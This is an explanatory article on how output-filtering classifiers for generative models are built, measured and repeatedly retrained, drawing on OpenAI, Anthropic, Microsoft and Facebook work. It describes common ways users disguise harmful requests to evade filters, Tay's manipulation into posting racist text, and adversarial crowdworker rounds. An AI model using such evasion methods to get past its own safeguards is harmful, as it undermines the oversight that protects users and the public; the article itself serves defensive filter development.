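# Filtering harmful outputs of generative models with repeatedly retrained classifiers

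## What an output filter is and where it sits

A generative model is a program that produces text or images in response to a request, called the prompt. These models sometimes produce material their developers do not want anyone to receive, such as abuse of a religious group or workable instructions for making a poison. An output filter is meant to catch that material before it reaches the user. It consists of a classifier, which is a second model that scores how likely a text or image is to be harmful; a threshold, which is the score at or above which the filter acts; and an action, such as replacing the reply with a short apology. The generator is the model whose outputs pass through the filter.

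A classifier learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless, and it makes mistakes. Some users look for those mistakes deliberately. Developers therefore collect the examples it got wrong, label them, add them to the training examples and retrain the classifier, usually many times over the life of a product.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes filtering as an extra layer on top of training-time alignment, which means training the generator itself to produce less harmful output. When a chatbot declines a request, it is hard to tell from outside whether the cause was its training or a classifier that stopped the reply. The programming interface for Anthropic's Claude models returns the same "refusal" marker in both cases, and only a second field shows which classifier was responsible.

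### One exchange, step by step

An older OpenAI guide for developers includes a working example in which a user asks for a detailed description of a scene from a violent film. The program sends the prompt to the generator, which begins to write, and at the same time to a classifier, which passes it. Once the reply is finished, the program sends that to the classifier as well, and this time the classifier flags it. Instead of the reply, the user sees a message that begins "Sorry, we're not permitted to give this answer."

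The filter flags a text when the classifier's score for it passes a threshold. Suppose the classifier gives the film scene 0.83 for violence. A filter with a threshold of 0.70 would block the scene, while one with a threshold of 0.90 would let it through. The guide advises that a creative-writing site might want a higher threshold than other businesses, so whether this block was a mistake depends partly on who runs the site. Another of the guide's prompts, from someone who would "kill for a cup of coffee", passes both checks. The classifier scores the sentence as a whole, so the word "kill" alone does not determine the result.

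Checking the prompt while the generator is already writing saves time, though the developer sometimes pays for text that nobody will read. Other timing details matter more for safety. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which documents the filter on its Azure cloud service, distinguishes replies delivered whole from those streamed piece by piece. When the filter flags a whole reply, the user normally gets none of it. A streamed reply continues until the filter detects a harmful segment, by which point the user may have read a good deal. If the filter fails or takes too long, the request still completes without filtering, and the response includes an error note. Microsoft advises developers to check for this note; those who don't won't know that the reply was unfiltered.

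A conversation can continue after a filter blocks a reply. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the classifiers on current Claude models can stop a reply before its first word or midway through, identify the policy area concerned, and in many cases pass the same request to another model. In the consumer apps, the second model is usually a less capable Claude model, so the user still gets an answer.

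### Checking the prompt, the reply, or both

A check on the input can block a request before the generator produces anything. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for the company's most capable public models, explains that the checks also cover stored memories, web search results and files, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block. But an input check cannot judge the reply, because it runs before the reply exists. The request for a film scene looked harmless, and the classifier flagged only the generator's output.

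An output check examines the text that would do the harm, but a reply can be impossible to judge without the question it answers. For example, "Yes, all of them" is harmless when the question is whether the mosques in a town open on Fridays, but hateful when the question is whether Muslims are terrorists. A classifier that receives only the reply must give it the same score in both cases.

The remedy is to judge prompt and reply together. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one way that Anthropic does this. After each reply, the system appends a short instruction, and the model that held the conversation fills in a brief assessment of whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether the model refused, and how high a priority the case should have for human review. This takes little extra compute because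 the model has already processed the conversation. Because the assessment comes after the reply, its main use is to find misuse and direct reviewers to it. The paper reports that since June 2026 the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

Image generators use the same arrangement. Microsoft's filter covers both image and text models, and OpenAI's classifier accepts images as well as text. In the OpenAI guide, an image of the First World War fails the check and one of a World Heritage site passes.

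### Toxic language, dangerous information and sensitive topics

As that war picture illustrates, much discussion of filters confuses an output's subject with the output itself. A picture of a war is not an act of violence, and a text about something ugly need not be ugly.

Toxic language is abusive language, such as slurs, threats or expressions of contempt for a person or group. A reply that calls Muslims vermin is toxic, even though it contains no dangerous information. Dangerous information is information that people can use to cause harm, such as instructions for making a virus more infectious. A classifier that has learned only to spot abuse will give those instructions a low score if they are written in polite, textbook-style prose. A sensitive topic is a subject, such as religion or politics, that people often discuss harmlessly but that easily causes offence. A reply that explains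 why many Muslims object to pictures of the Prophet Muhammad is on a sensitive topic, but it is neither toxic nor dangerous, even if some readers dislike it.

Companies' lists of harms differ. The main categories in Microsoft's filter are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and dangerous biology doesn't clearly fit any of them. Anthropic names cyberattack, biology, the development of competing AI models and attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. Hate speech would have to fall under its leftover category for "general harms". Two filters can therefore both be good at catching "harmful content" even if there is little overlap in what they catch.

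Microsoft's hate category covers content that attacks people, or uses discriminatory language about them, on the basis of attributes such as race, disability or religion, but it does not forbid religion as a subject. The violence category is broader. Its definition includes language that "describes weapons, guns and related entities", which fits plenty of military history and a fair amount of scripture. The filter therefore relies on its four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) to separate harmful text from harmless text. It labels text at the "safe" level and lets it through.

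A filter that blocks by topic can also block harmless text. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. The size of the cut implies that the company had concluded most of the blocked biology was harmless. The remaining blocks still largely follow subject matter. Anthropic calls them "intentionally broad", lists virology, toxicology and drug design among the affected fields, and does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research. Some developers build classifiers to detect a topic itself rather than harm.

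### Counting the errors

A filter can make two kinds of error. It can flag a harmless output, which is called a false alarm, or let a harmful one through, which is called a miss. The table gives invented counts for 100 outputs.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Harmless | 4 (false alarms) | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall, the share of harmful items that the filter flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that the filter flags, is 4 out of 90, or about 4.4%.

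F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 0.73 here. The harmonic mean is used because it stays low when either precision or recall is low. A useless filter that flagged all 100 outputs would have perfect recall and 10% precision. The ordinary average of the two would be 55%, while the F1 would be 0.18.

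Precision and the false-positive rate both concern false alarms, and readers often confuse them. In the table, a third of the flags are wrong, yet the filter flags fewer than one in twenty harmless outputs. The gap between these two figures depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, which is 10% in the table, a high figure.

Zhang and colleagues report that, on Claude Fable 5, the self-assessment method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a method with these rates would catch 780 of the 1,000 harmful conversations in a million and raise 9,990 false alarms, a precision of about 7%. That may be acceptable for a system that sends cases for a second look, but a system that blocks replies would block them in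 nearly 13 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not account for harm that both miss.

### Why one round of training is not enough

All such figures describe a classifier at one time, on one set of examples, and the examples it faces can change quickly. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American girl and learned from its exchanges with people on Twitter. Its developers had prepared safe answers on certain contentious subjects, including the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. On subjects without prepared answers, users fed Tay racist and sexist phrases, often through a "repeat after me" function, and Tay posted them. Some of the worst replies were not repetition. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up". Microsoft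 shut the service down 16 hours after launch, by which time Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack.

Tay is an imperfect precedent because it picked up its language from the people baiting it, and its prepared answers were fixed rules for a few subjects, unlike a modern classifier. But the same weakness applies to classifiers. Microsoft had guarded against the dangers its staff had thought of, and a motivated public found others in less than a day. Failures can also occur without an attacker. Tay's successor, Zo, once told a reporter that the Quran was violent during a conversation about healthcare, a subject where most testers wouldn't look for religious offence.

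Users still probe the filter, and BlueDot Impact lists the usual ways they disguise a text: changing the language, adding a fictional frame, and replacing telltale words with innocuous ones. Language also changes without anyone trying to evade the filter. People coin new insults and turn neutral words into hostile ones, so slang that first appears in June is missing from the training data of a classifier trained in January. Differences between languages can also distort the scores. BlueDot Impact cites an earlier study in which the Perspective API, a well-known classifier for toxic comments, was significantly more likely to label a text toxic if it was in German.

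Developers also discover harms that nobody had listed. Anthropic says it will revise its *Usage Policy* (2026), the rules that its safeguards enforce, as it learns about "unanticipated risks". Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) draws on new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, and adds controls for cases in which a model takes physical actions on its own. Most of the changes clarify existing rules, but when a boundary moves, some of the classifier's existing training labels become wrong. Retraining also has to correct filters that block too much. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks and uses the reports to narrow its filters.

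Shortcomings in these classifiers can now delay a product. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause delayed some launches. News coverage partly merged it with another decision from the same essay, to delay the training of the next model by at least six weeks, which ABC News covers in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Only the release pause depends on the quality of the filters. The classifiers that Anthropic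 describes for its strongest public models mainly screen for help with cyberattacks and dangerous biology, so the pause is better evidence about filters for dangerous information than about filters for toxic language.

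## How the first classifier is trained

A developer needs labelled examples to train the first classifier. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) gives an unusually full account of how OpenAI did this for its 2022 moderation system. That system has since been replaced, and language models now do much of the work its annotators did by hand, but developers still face most of the same problems. Training the first classifier involves five steps: write the taxonomy, collect examples, label them, train, and check the labels.

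### Writing the taxonomy

A taxonomy is the written list of harm categories, with their boundaries, that labels follow. OpenAI's had five main categories (sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment) and graded the first three by severity. A call to kill every member of a group and a claim that they are dishonest are both hateful, but they can have very different consequences, and a single label would hide that. These were the grades for hate:

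| Label | What it covers | Treated as |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | Hateful content that threatens or calls for violence | Harmful |
| H1 | Derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | Harmful |
| H0.a | Neutral statements that refer to a group's identity | Harmless |
| H0.b | Hate speech in context, such as a quotation given in order to comment on it | Harmless |

The two harmless labels matter as much as the harmful ones. "Most people in Indonesia are Muslim" belongs under H0.a, and a historian's passage that quotes a medieval sermon against the Jews to explain it belongs under H0.b. Both texts contain words that also appear in hate speech, so without these labels an annotator would have to guess whether the texts are harmful. Markov and colleagues say that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement during labelling.

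The categories apply to a text on its own, so "I will kill you" counts as violence even in a novel. Much of the data came from a US context, and OpenAI designed the categories to fit that data. Only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English.

### Collecting the first examples

Harmful text is so rare that a developer needs a classifier to find the examples for training one. This is called the cold-start problem. Among the user prompts that OpenAI sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At the second rate, annotators would have to read nearly 590,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 100 threats. A rough classifier can pick out the examples most worth labelling, a method called active learning, but it must first be trained on other data.

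Classifiers trained on public datasets performed poorly on OpenAI's live traffic. One cause was distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier is trained on and the data it is used on. OpenAI's users often wrote long prompts containing worked examples, while the public datasets held mostly short texts from sources such as Twitter and Wikipedia. An early version of the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because so many of its hateful training examples were tweets.

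The other cause was that public datasets follow someone else's taxonomy. When Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's classifier with the Perspective API, OpenAI's did better on hate as OpenAI defined it, and Perspective did better on a test set of "toxic" comments from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. OpenAI's taxonomy had no "toxic" category.

An experiment with three training sets shows how much the source of the data mattered. The first set held about 90,000 public examples, some of which OpenAI's own annotators had labelled. The second added 69,000 synthetic examples, made from templates or by a language model. The third added 60,000 labelled samples of live traffic. The scores below measure performance on live traffic as the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses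 scores about the base rate.

| Category | Public | Public + synthetic | Public + synthetic + live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The live samples were the smallest batch, but they raised every score in the table more than the synthetic samples had. For self-harm, the classifier was nearly useless until it was trained on real cases. The experiment never added live data without the synthetic data, so it doesn't show how much the synthetic samples still contributed once the live data was added.

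OpenAI also tried to use unlabelled live text through domain-adversarial training. A second small network is trained to distinguish public text from live text using the classifier's internal representations, while the classifier is trained to make this difficult. The aim is to make the classifier rely less on quirks of one source, such as the "#" sign. When all the labelled data was public, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. When labelled live data was added, the gain shrank to about 0.01, and the score for hate fell slightly. The method is therefore useful mainly until labelled live data is available.

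### When synthetic text helps

Results in the table's synthetic column are uneven because they mostly reflect one narrow fix. The 69,000 examples came from templates meant to stop the classifier from treating the mere name of a group as hateful. The examples helped with hate, did little for self-harm, and coincided with a worse score for graphic violence.

For the cold start, OpenAI had GPT-3, then its language model, write examples of self-harm and graphic violence, for which public data was hard to find. OpenAI filled a prompt template with a randomly chosen narrator, time of the act, type of text, and word that had to appear, such as "camera". It also barred GPT-3 from using the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier would have to learn more than the phrase. Later, for categories that still lacked enough examples, the team showed the generator real harmful texts, asked for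 more like them, and sent the results to annotators. Markov and colleagues report a clear improvement from this.

Then they generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled ones. Instead of using annotators, they labelled a text harmful if its prompt had asked for harmful text. The classifier's performance fell. They attribute this to already having a large, good dataset and to wrong labels in the new text. Synthetic text was useful to them when they had almost no other data, or when a person checked the generated text.

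### Labelling

People disagree about what is hateful, and vague instructions make this worse because each annotator falls back on personal judgement. OpenAI held regular calibration sessions in which staff reviewed ambiguous cases and examples that outside annotators and the company's own auditors had labelled differently. After each session, staff rewrote the instructions with sharper definitions and more examples.

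The auditors also had to measure how well the annotators were doing. Rechecking a random sample and counting how often the annotator was right would not show this, because hateful content made up just 0.17% of randomly sampled traffic. An annotator who marked everything "not hateful" without reading it would agree with the auditor more than 99.8% of the time.

OpenAI's audit drew 20 samples per category: 10 that annotators labelled harmful, and 10 to which the current classifier gave a probability above 50%. The first group reveals harmless texts that annotators wrongly marked as harmful, while the second gives some idea of the harmful texts they missed. The team treated the auditor's labels as correct and calculated the annotators' F1 score for each category. The scores could show, for instance, that a group needed retraining on harassment but not on violence. An estimate from 20 samples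 is noisy, but regular audits can at least show a trend.

Calibration gets annotators to apply the rules as the company interprets them, but their labels can still be wrong. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Waseem in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers over what counted as hate speech. They also warn that settling disagreements by majority vote can erase the views of the minority the speech is about.

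### The training objective

OpenAI's classifier started as a small GPT model already trained on a large body of text. The team replaced the model's final layer, which predicts the next word, with eight small networks called heads. Each head turns the model's internal representation of the text into one score between 0 and 1. Five heads covered the main categories, and three covered the most severe grades: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats, and graphic violence. A text can score high on several heads. Using separate heads caused less interference between categories than using a single network with eight outputs, and it required fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

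Training needs a measure of how wrong each score is. The standard one for a yes-or-no label is binary cross-entropy:

L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Here y is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, p is the classifier's score, and log is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms counts for any example, since the other is multiplied by zero. For a harmful text, the loss is about 0.11 if the score is 0.9, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. With eight heads, the losses for the eight categories are added together. The training program works through the examples in batches, adjusting the parameters slightly each time to lower the loss. OpenAI's training program went over the whole dataset at most three times.

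The formula gives a large loss when a confident prediction contradicts the label, even if the label is wrong. Training on a wrong label therefore pushes a classifier that was confidently right towards the error.

### Checking the labels

To find such errors, OpenAI periodically split its training set in two, trained a separate model on each half, and had each model score the half it had not seen. It flagged the examples where the model's prediction contradicted the label. Auditors checked a random sample of these, and if more than 30% were mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged examples. This works well for slips but much less well for mistakes in the labelling instructions, because both halves of the data will contain the same mistake and the models' predictions will match the wrong labels.

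A classifier can also learn a wrong rule from examples that are all labelled correctly. This one tended to score the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful, because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. To find similar cases, the team deleted words from training examples for as long as the score stayed above 0.8. On average, this shortened a text from 722 characters to 16, and the remaining fragment showed what the classifier had been relying on. The team estimated that about 97% of these fragments really were unsafe. The rest included stray punctuation and long passages that the model seemed to have memorised.

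### From a written constitution to training data

In 2025 Anthropic published a method that replaces most of the collecting and labelling with text from a language model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is forbidden and what is allowed. In the published example, which concerns chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, along with ways round export controls and supplier checks. The allowed list, headed "harmless", is much longer. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as fermentation and fireworks, and unrelated everyday requests, such as making a sandwich. It also includes creating a fake ID and planning an assassination, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons content and other safeguards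 have to handle other harms.

The constitution becomes a classifier in these steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, a language model without the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, writes questions that span all the categories on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to the questions.
3. Another language model removes accidental refusals. An apology filed under "harmful answers" would teach the classifier to flag apologies.
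4. A program multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions and applying known jailbreak techniques.
5. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
6. The team adds large pools of harmless questions and answers, collected from contractors, to keep false alarms down.
7. The team fine-tunes one language model on the prompts and another on the replies. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on data for a particular task.

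The classifier for replies has to work while the generator is still writing, so it gives a new score after every token, a word or piece of a word. Its training objective extends the formula above:

L = λ · L(next token) + Σ BCE( y, p(harmful | first t tokens) ), summed over t = 1 … T

BCE is binary cross-entropy, T is the length of the reply, and y is the label of the complete reply. Every beginning of a harmful reply is therefore labelled "harmful", even if the first sentence is innocent, which trains the classifier to predict early whether a reply will become harmful. The first term keeps some weight, set by λ, on ordinary next-word prediction to reduce overfitting. As training goes on, the program gradually replaces each score with the highest score so far in the reply, because a single high score is enough to stop the reply when the classifier is in use.

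This looks like the bulk synthetic labelling that had failed at OpenAI. The different result could be because the generators of 2025 were far better than GPT-3, because the refusal filter removes one large source of wrong labels, or because Anthropic had no large human-labelled set for the new text to dilute. Neither paper compares these explanations. Sharma and colleagues found that more training data and more kinds of transformation generally made the classifier more robust. They also warn that low-quality synthetic attacks can make it worse, which fits OpenAI's experience, though they say that not all of their practical tips come from controlled experiments.

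Refining the list of allowed content reduces false alarms. Making the list much longer was one of the changes that made an early prototype, which blocked far too much, usable. Like the two labels for harmless text in the hate category of OpenAI's taxonomy, the list fills the training data with harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. One entry is "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons".

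The great advantage is speed. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the list and generate fresh data without waiting for real cases or asking annotators to read them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same method for the successor system. But the developer loses the direct link to real use that greatly improved OpenAI's scores. The examples are a language model's predictions of what people will ask, and the labels depend largely on what the model was prompted to write. The classifier must also be retrained whenever the constitution changes. The method requires a capable model that doesn't refuse, which few organisations outside the large laboratories have.

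### Guard models

Most developers download a guard model, a language model that someone else has already trained as a classifier, rather than train one from scratch. It takes a set of instructions and the conversation to be judged, and outputs a short verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", often with a category. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. Training again uses cross-entropy, computed on the words of the verdict.

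Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023. According to *Opir* (2026), which introduces a smaller rival, Meta fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a dataset organised around six categories. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, lists the guard models that followed, and these are some of them:

| Guard model | Year | Parameters | Training examples | Takes custom categories |
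|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 7 billion | 13,997 | No |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2024 | 2 billion | 10,500 | No |
| Nemotron Guard (NVIDIA) | 2025 | 8 billion | 514,617 | Yes |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 2025 | 0.6 to 8 billion | 1.19 million | No |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | 0.6 and 8 billion | 2.80 million | Yes |

The models have stayed about the same size while the largest training set has grown two-hundredfold. Machines produce some of the added data. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) notes that PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model, was trained on a mixture of machine-translated and naturally occurring conversations. Translation makes it easier to cover more languages, but an insult that exists only in Urdu will not appear in data translated from English.

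A developer who adopts a guard model also adopts its taxonomy. The third Llama Guard sorts harm into 14 categories and ShieldGemma into four. Qwen3Guard, as *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes it, has a third verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, which suits sensitive topics better than a forced choice. Neither the categories nor the extra verdict helps a religious education site that wants to allow harsh criticism of doctrine but forbid mockery of believers, if the model's makers drew the line elsewhere. The last column of the table is also less clear-cut than it looks. *Opir* describes the first Llama Guard as giving its verdict in light of a policy written into the prompt, so a developer could always edit the categories, though the verdicts might not follow the edit.

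### Classifiers that read the policy

The newest approach trains a model to apply rules in general, and supplies the specific rules only when there is content to classify. A developer can then change a rule by editing a document. However, a language model has already learned roughly what hate speech looks like, and it can score well on most tests by using that knowledge instead of the document.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) addressed this difficulty with what they call contradictory example training, in which a model sees the same text many times under different policies, with different correct answers. For example, a mildly condescending remark about a religious group breaks a broad policy that forbids slights but is allowed under a narrow one that forbids only threats of violence. A model that ignores the policy must get one of the two wrong. For each of seven subjects,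 including hate speech, harassment and drug sales, the team wrote a moderately strict policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects they also made small edits to each version, such as dropping one protected group, which gave 15 to 25 policies per subject.

This only works if each policy has one right answer for each text, so the team needed a way to find vague wording. They wrote a policy and had a language model paraphrase it, then had an automated labeller built on GPT-4 label the same texts under both versions. The team accepted the labels that matched. People read the remaining texts, corrected their labels and clarified the policy. The team repeated this process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. They call the method binocular labelling. It serves the same purpose as OpenAI's calibration sessions, but compares two wordings instead of two annotators.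 People have much less to read, but since nobody checks the matching labels, they miss any misreading that the labeller makes under both wordings.

The resulting model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters. It takes a policy and a text as input and outputs 1 or 0. The team tested it on texts and policy versions that were absent from its training data. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns show F1 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o and for two guard models with fixed taxonomies.

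| Test | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (own test) | 89 | 93 | 91 | 87 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech (Ethos, a public test) | 80 | 88 | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxic speech | 93 | 87 | 90 | 75 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 96 | 83 | 89 | 82 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 83 | 93 | 88 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 69 | 78 | 73 | 30 | – | 52 |

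On hate speech, CoPE beats Llama Guard 3 by 17 points on the team's own test, but by only one point on Ethos, which other researchers built. Part of the larger lead arises because the team's test asks models to follow particular policies, which CoPE does and a fixed-taxonomy model cannot. But the test policies also closely resemble the training policies, and the labels came from the same process, which may favor CoPE. CoPE therefore seems to match good fixed classifiers on ordinary hate speech and to do better where the rules are unusual. GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the paper appeared in December 2025.

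CoPE is flexible, but it has several limitations. The team trained and tested it only on English and has not audited it for bias between groups. It gives no reasons for its verdicts. It needs a policy explicit enough that different readers would reach the same verdicts, so a rule like "nothing offensive to believers" would not work. The policies it learned from also avoid questions of whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Because CoPE will enforce any policy, censors could use it too. Chakrabarti and colleagues quote a 2023 Freedom House finding that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning against disfavoured political, social and religious speech.

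OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two free models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that reason in writing about a developer's policy before they give a label. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that when the larger model was given several policies at once, it got every label right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much bigger general model. The report also describes the models' limitations. They are slow and expensive to run on everything, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its own internal equivalent checks. The written reasoning may cite rules that are not in the policy, and a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate.

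Models that classify by reading a written policy have since done poorly on harder tests. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models long conversations with policies of 16 to 33 rules on average, and asked for the exact set of rules that each conversation broke. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model found the exact set in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, 2.0% when some rules made exceptions to others, and 0.2% when the policy also used invented concepts. GPT-5.5, the best model overall in that June 2026 test, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%. A filter that only has to block or pass could do much better, because a typical conversation broke about six rules and one mistake failed the whole case. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context, the gpt-oss-safeguard score for rules with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, so much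 of the difficulty lay in combining the rules.

A common error in that test was that models matched a keyword without accounting for who was speaking, so they treated statements the chatbot had only reported or denied as ones it endorsed. OpenAI's annotators used the label H0.b to draw the same distinction.

Newer guards do better on simpler questions. The 4-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* (2026) gives the right yes-or-no verdict 89.30% of the time on one test of custom policies and 71.82% on another. But a right verdict doesn't prove that the model used the policy. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this with conversations that broke a rule. They deleted that rule from the policy and asked again, which made "safe" the correct answer. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to follow custom policies, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. A small general-purpose model with no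 such training switched in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Shuffling the order of the rules, which should not affect the verdict, cut DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 points. Li and colleagues conclude that its specialised training had weakened an ability that ordinary models keep. CoPE's contradictory examples target this fault, but they did not test CoPE. For now, a developer who deletes a rule has to check on labelled examples that the verdicts have changed accordingly.

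## Retraining in rounds against people who try to fool the classifier

Developers can hire people to look for a classifier's mistakes rather than wait for users to find them. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) at Facebook's AI laboratory turned this idea into a procedure that several later projects build on. Their paper, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, takes its name from an exercise in writing secure software.

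### The loop

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Build.** Train a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about a tenth of them offensive.
2. **Break.** Ask crowdworkers for messages that they consider offensive but the classifier marks as safe.
3. **Fix.** Retrain on the Wikipedia comments plus the successful messages from every round so far.
4. **Repeat** the second and third steps with the retrained classifier.

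Let W be the Wikipedia data and Bₖ the messages collected in round k. The team trains classifier Aₙ on W ∪ B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ. A message enters Bₙ₊₁ only if a worker considers it offensive and both Aₙ and the original classifier, A₀, classify it as inoffensive.

"Offensive" meant anything the worker would not send in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online. Workers played for five points at a time, with two tries at each point, so they could see what the classifier caught and adjust. The team ran three rounds and collected 1,000 messages in each. For comparison, they also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. For every offensive message, they added nine harmless ones from conversations in which strangers discuss their hobbies.

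The classifier became much harder to fool. Workers scored an average of 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for the original classifier, the three retrained ones, and one trained on the 3,000 ordinary messages instead.

| Test set | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Ordinary messages |
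|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 | 13.7 |
| All attacks | 0 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 | 41.8 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |

The zeros follow from the design, since a message counted only if those classifiers had passed it. In the last two columns, which used the same number of new examples, the adversarial messages gave an F1 of 67.6 on all attacks and the ordinary ones gave 41.8. Ordinary messages helped a good deal against the first round but very little against the third, so the classifier lacked a particular kind of example.

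The score of 67.6 still slightly overstates the third classifier's performance, because workers wrote the test messages to fool its predecessors and nobody had yet tried to fool the third. Even so, it caught only 50 of the 100 offensive messages in the round-three test set.

### How the attacks changed

The workers soon swore much less. Words from a list of obscenities appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary offensive messages, 2.6% of those from the first adversarial round and 1.2% of those from the third. The word "not" became more common, rising from 2.8% of ordinary messages to 9.8% in round three.

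To see what had replaced the swearing, annotators read 100 ordinary messages and 100 from the first adversarial round without knowing which were which. Figures of speech appeared in 11% of the ordinary messages and 19% of the adversarial ones. One adversarial message contained the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", which has no offensive word in it. Messages that require knowledge of the world, such as which foods a culture finds repellent, rose from 8% to 14%. Personal bullying fell from 60% to 28%, while abuse of protected groups rose from 16% to 25%. This change in targets matters more than the decline in swearing for a filter meant to catch religious hatred, because it suggests that this kind of classifier was weaker on contempt for groups than on insults to individuals.

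### The price in false alarms

On the original Wikipedia test, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1% over the three rounds, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. For every 1,000 offensive comments, the original classifier would catch 815 and wrongly flag about 141 harmless ones. The third retrained classifier would catch 46 more offensive comments but wrongly flag about 205 more harmless ones. The classifier trained on ordinary messages had a precision of 82.2%, so extra data alone does not explain the drop.

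Two causes seem likely, though the experiment does not separate them. After each round, Dinan and colleagues adjusted the classifier's cut-off to suit the adversarial messages, and a lower cut-off produces this pattern of higher recall and lower precision. The harmless examples may also have been too easy. If the offensive messages are full of negation and metaphor while the harmless ones are small talk about hobbies, a classifier can learn to treat negation and metaphor as signs of offence. It may then wrongly flag arguments between Wikipedia editors, which contain plenty of both.

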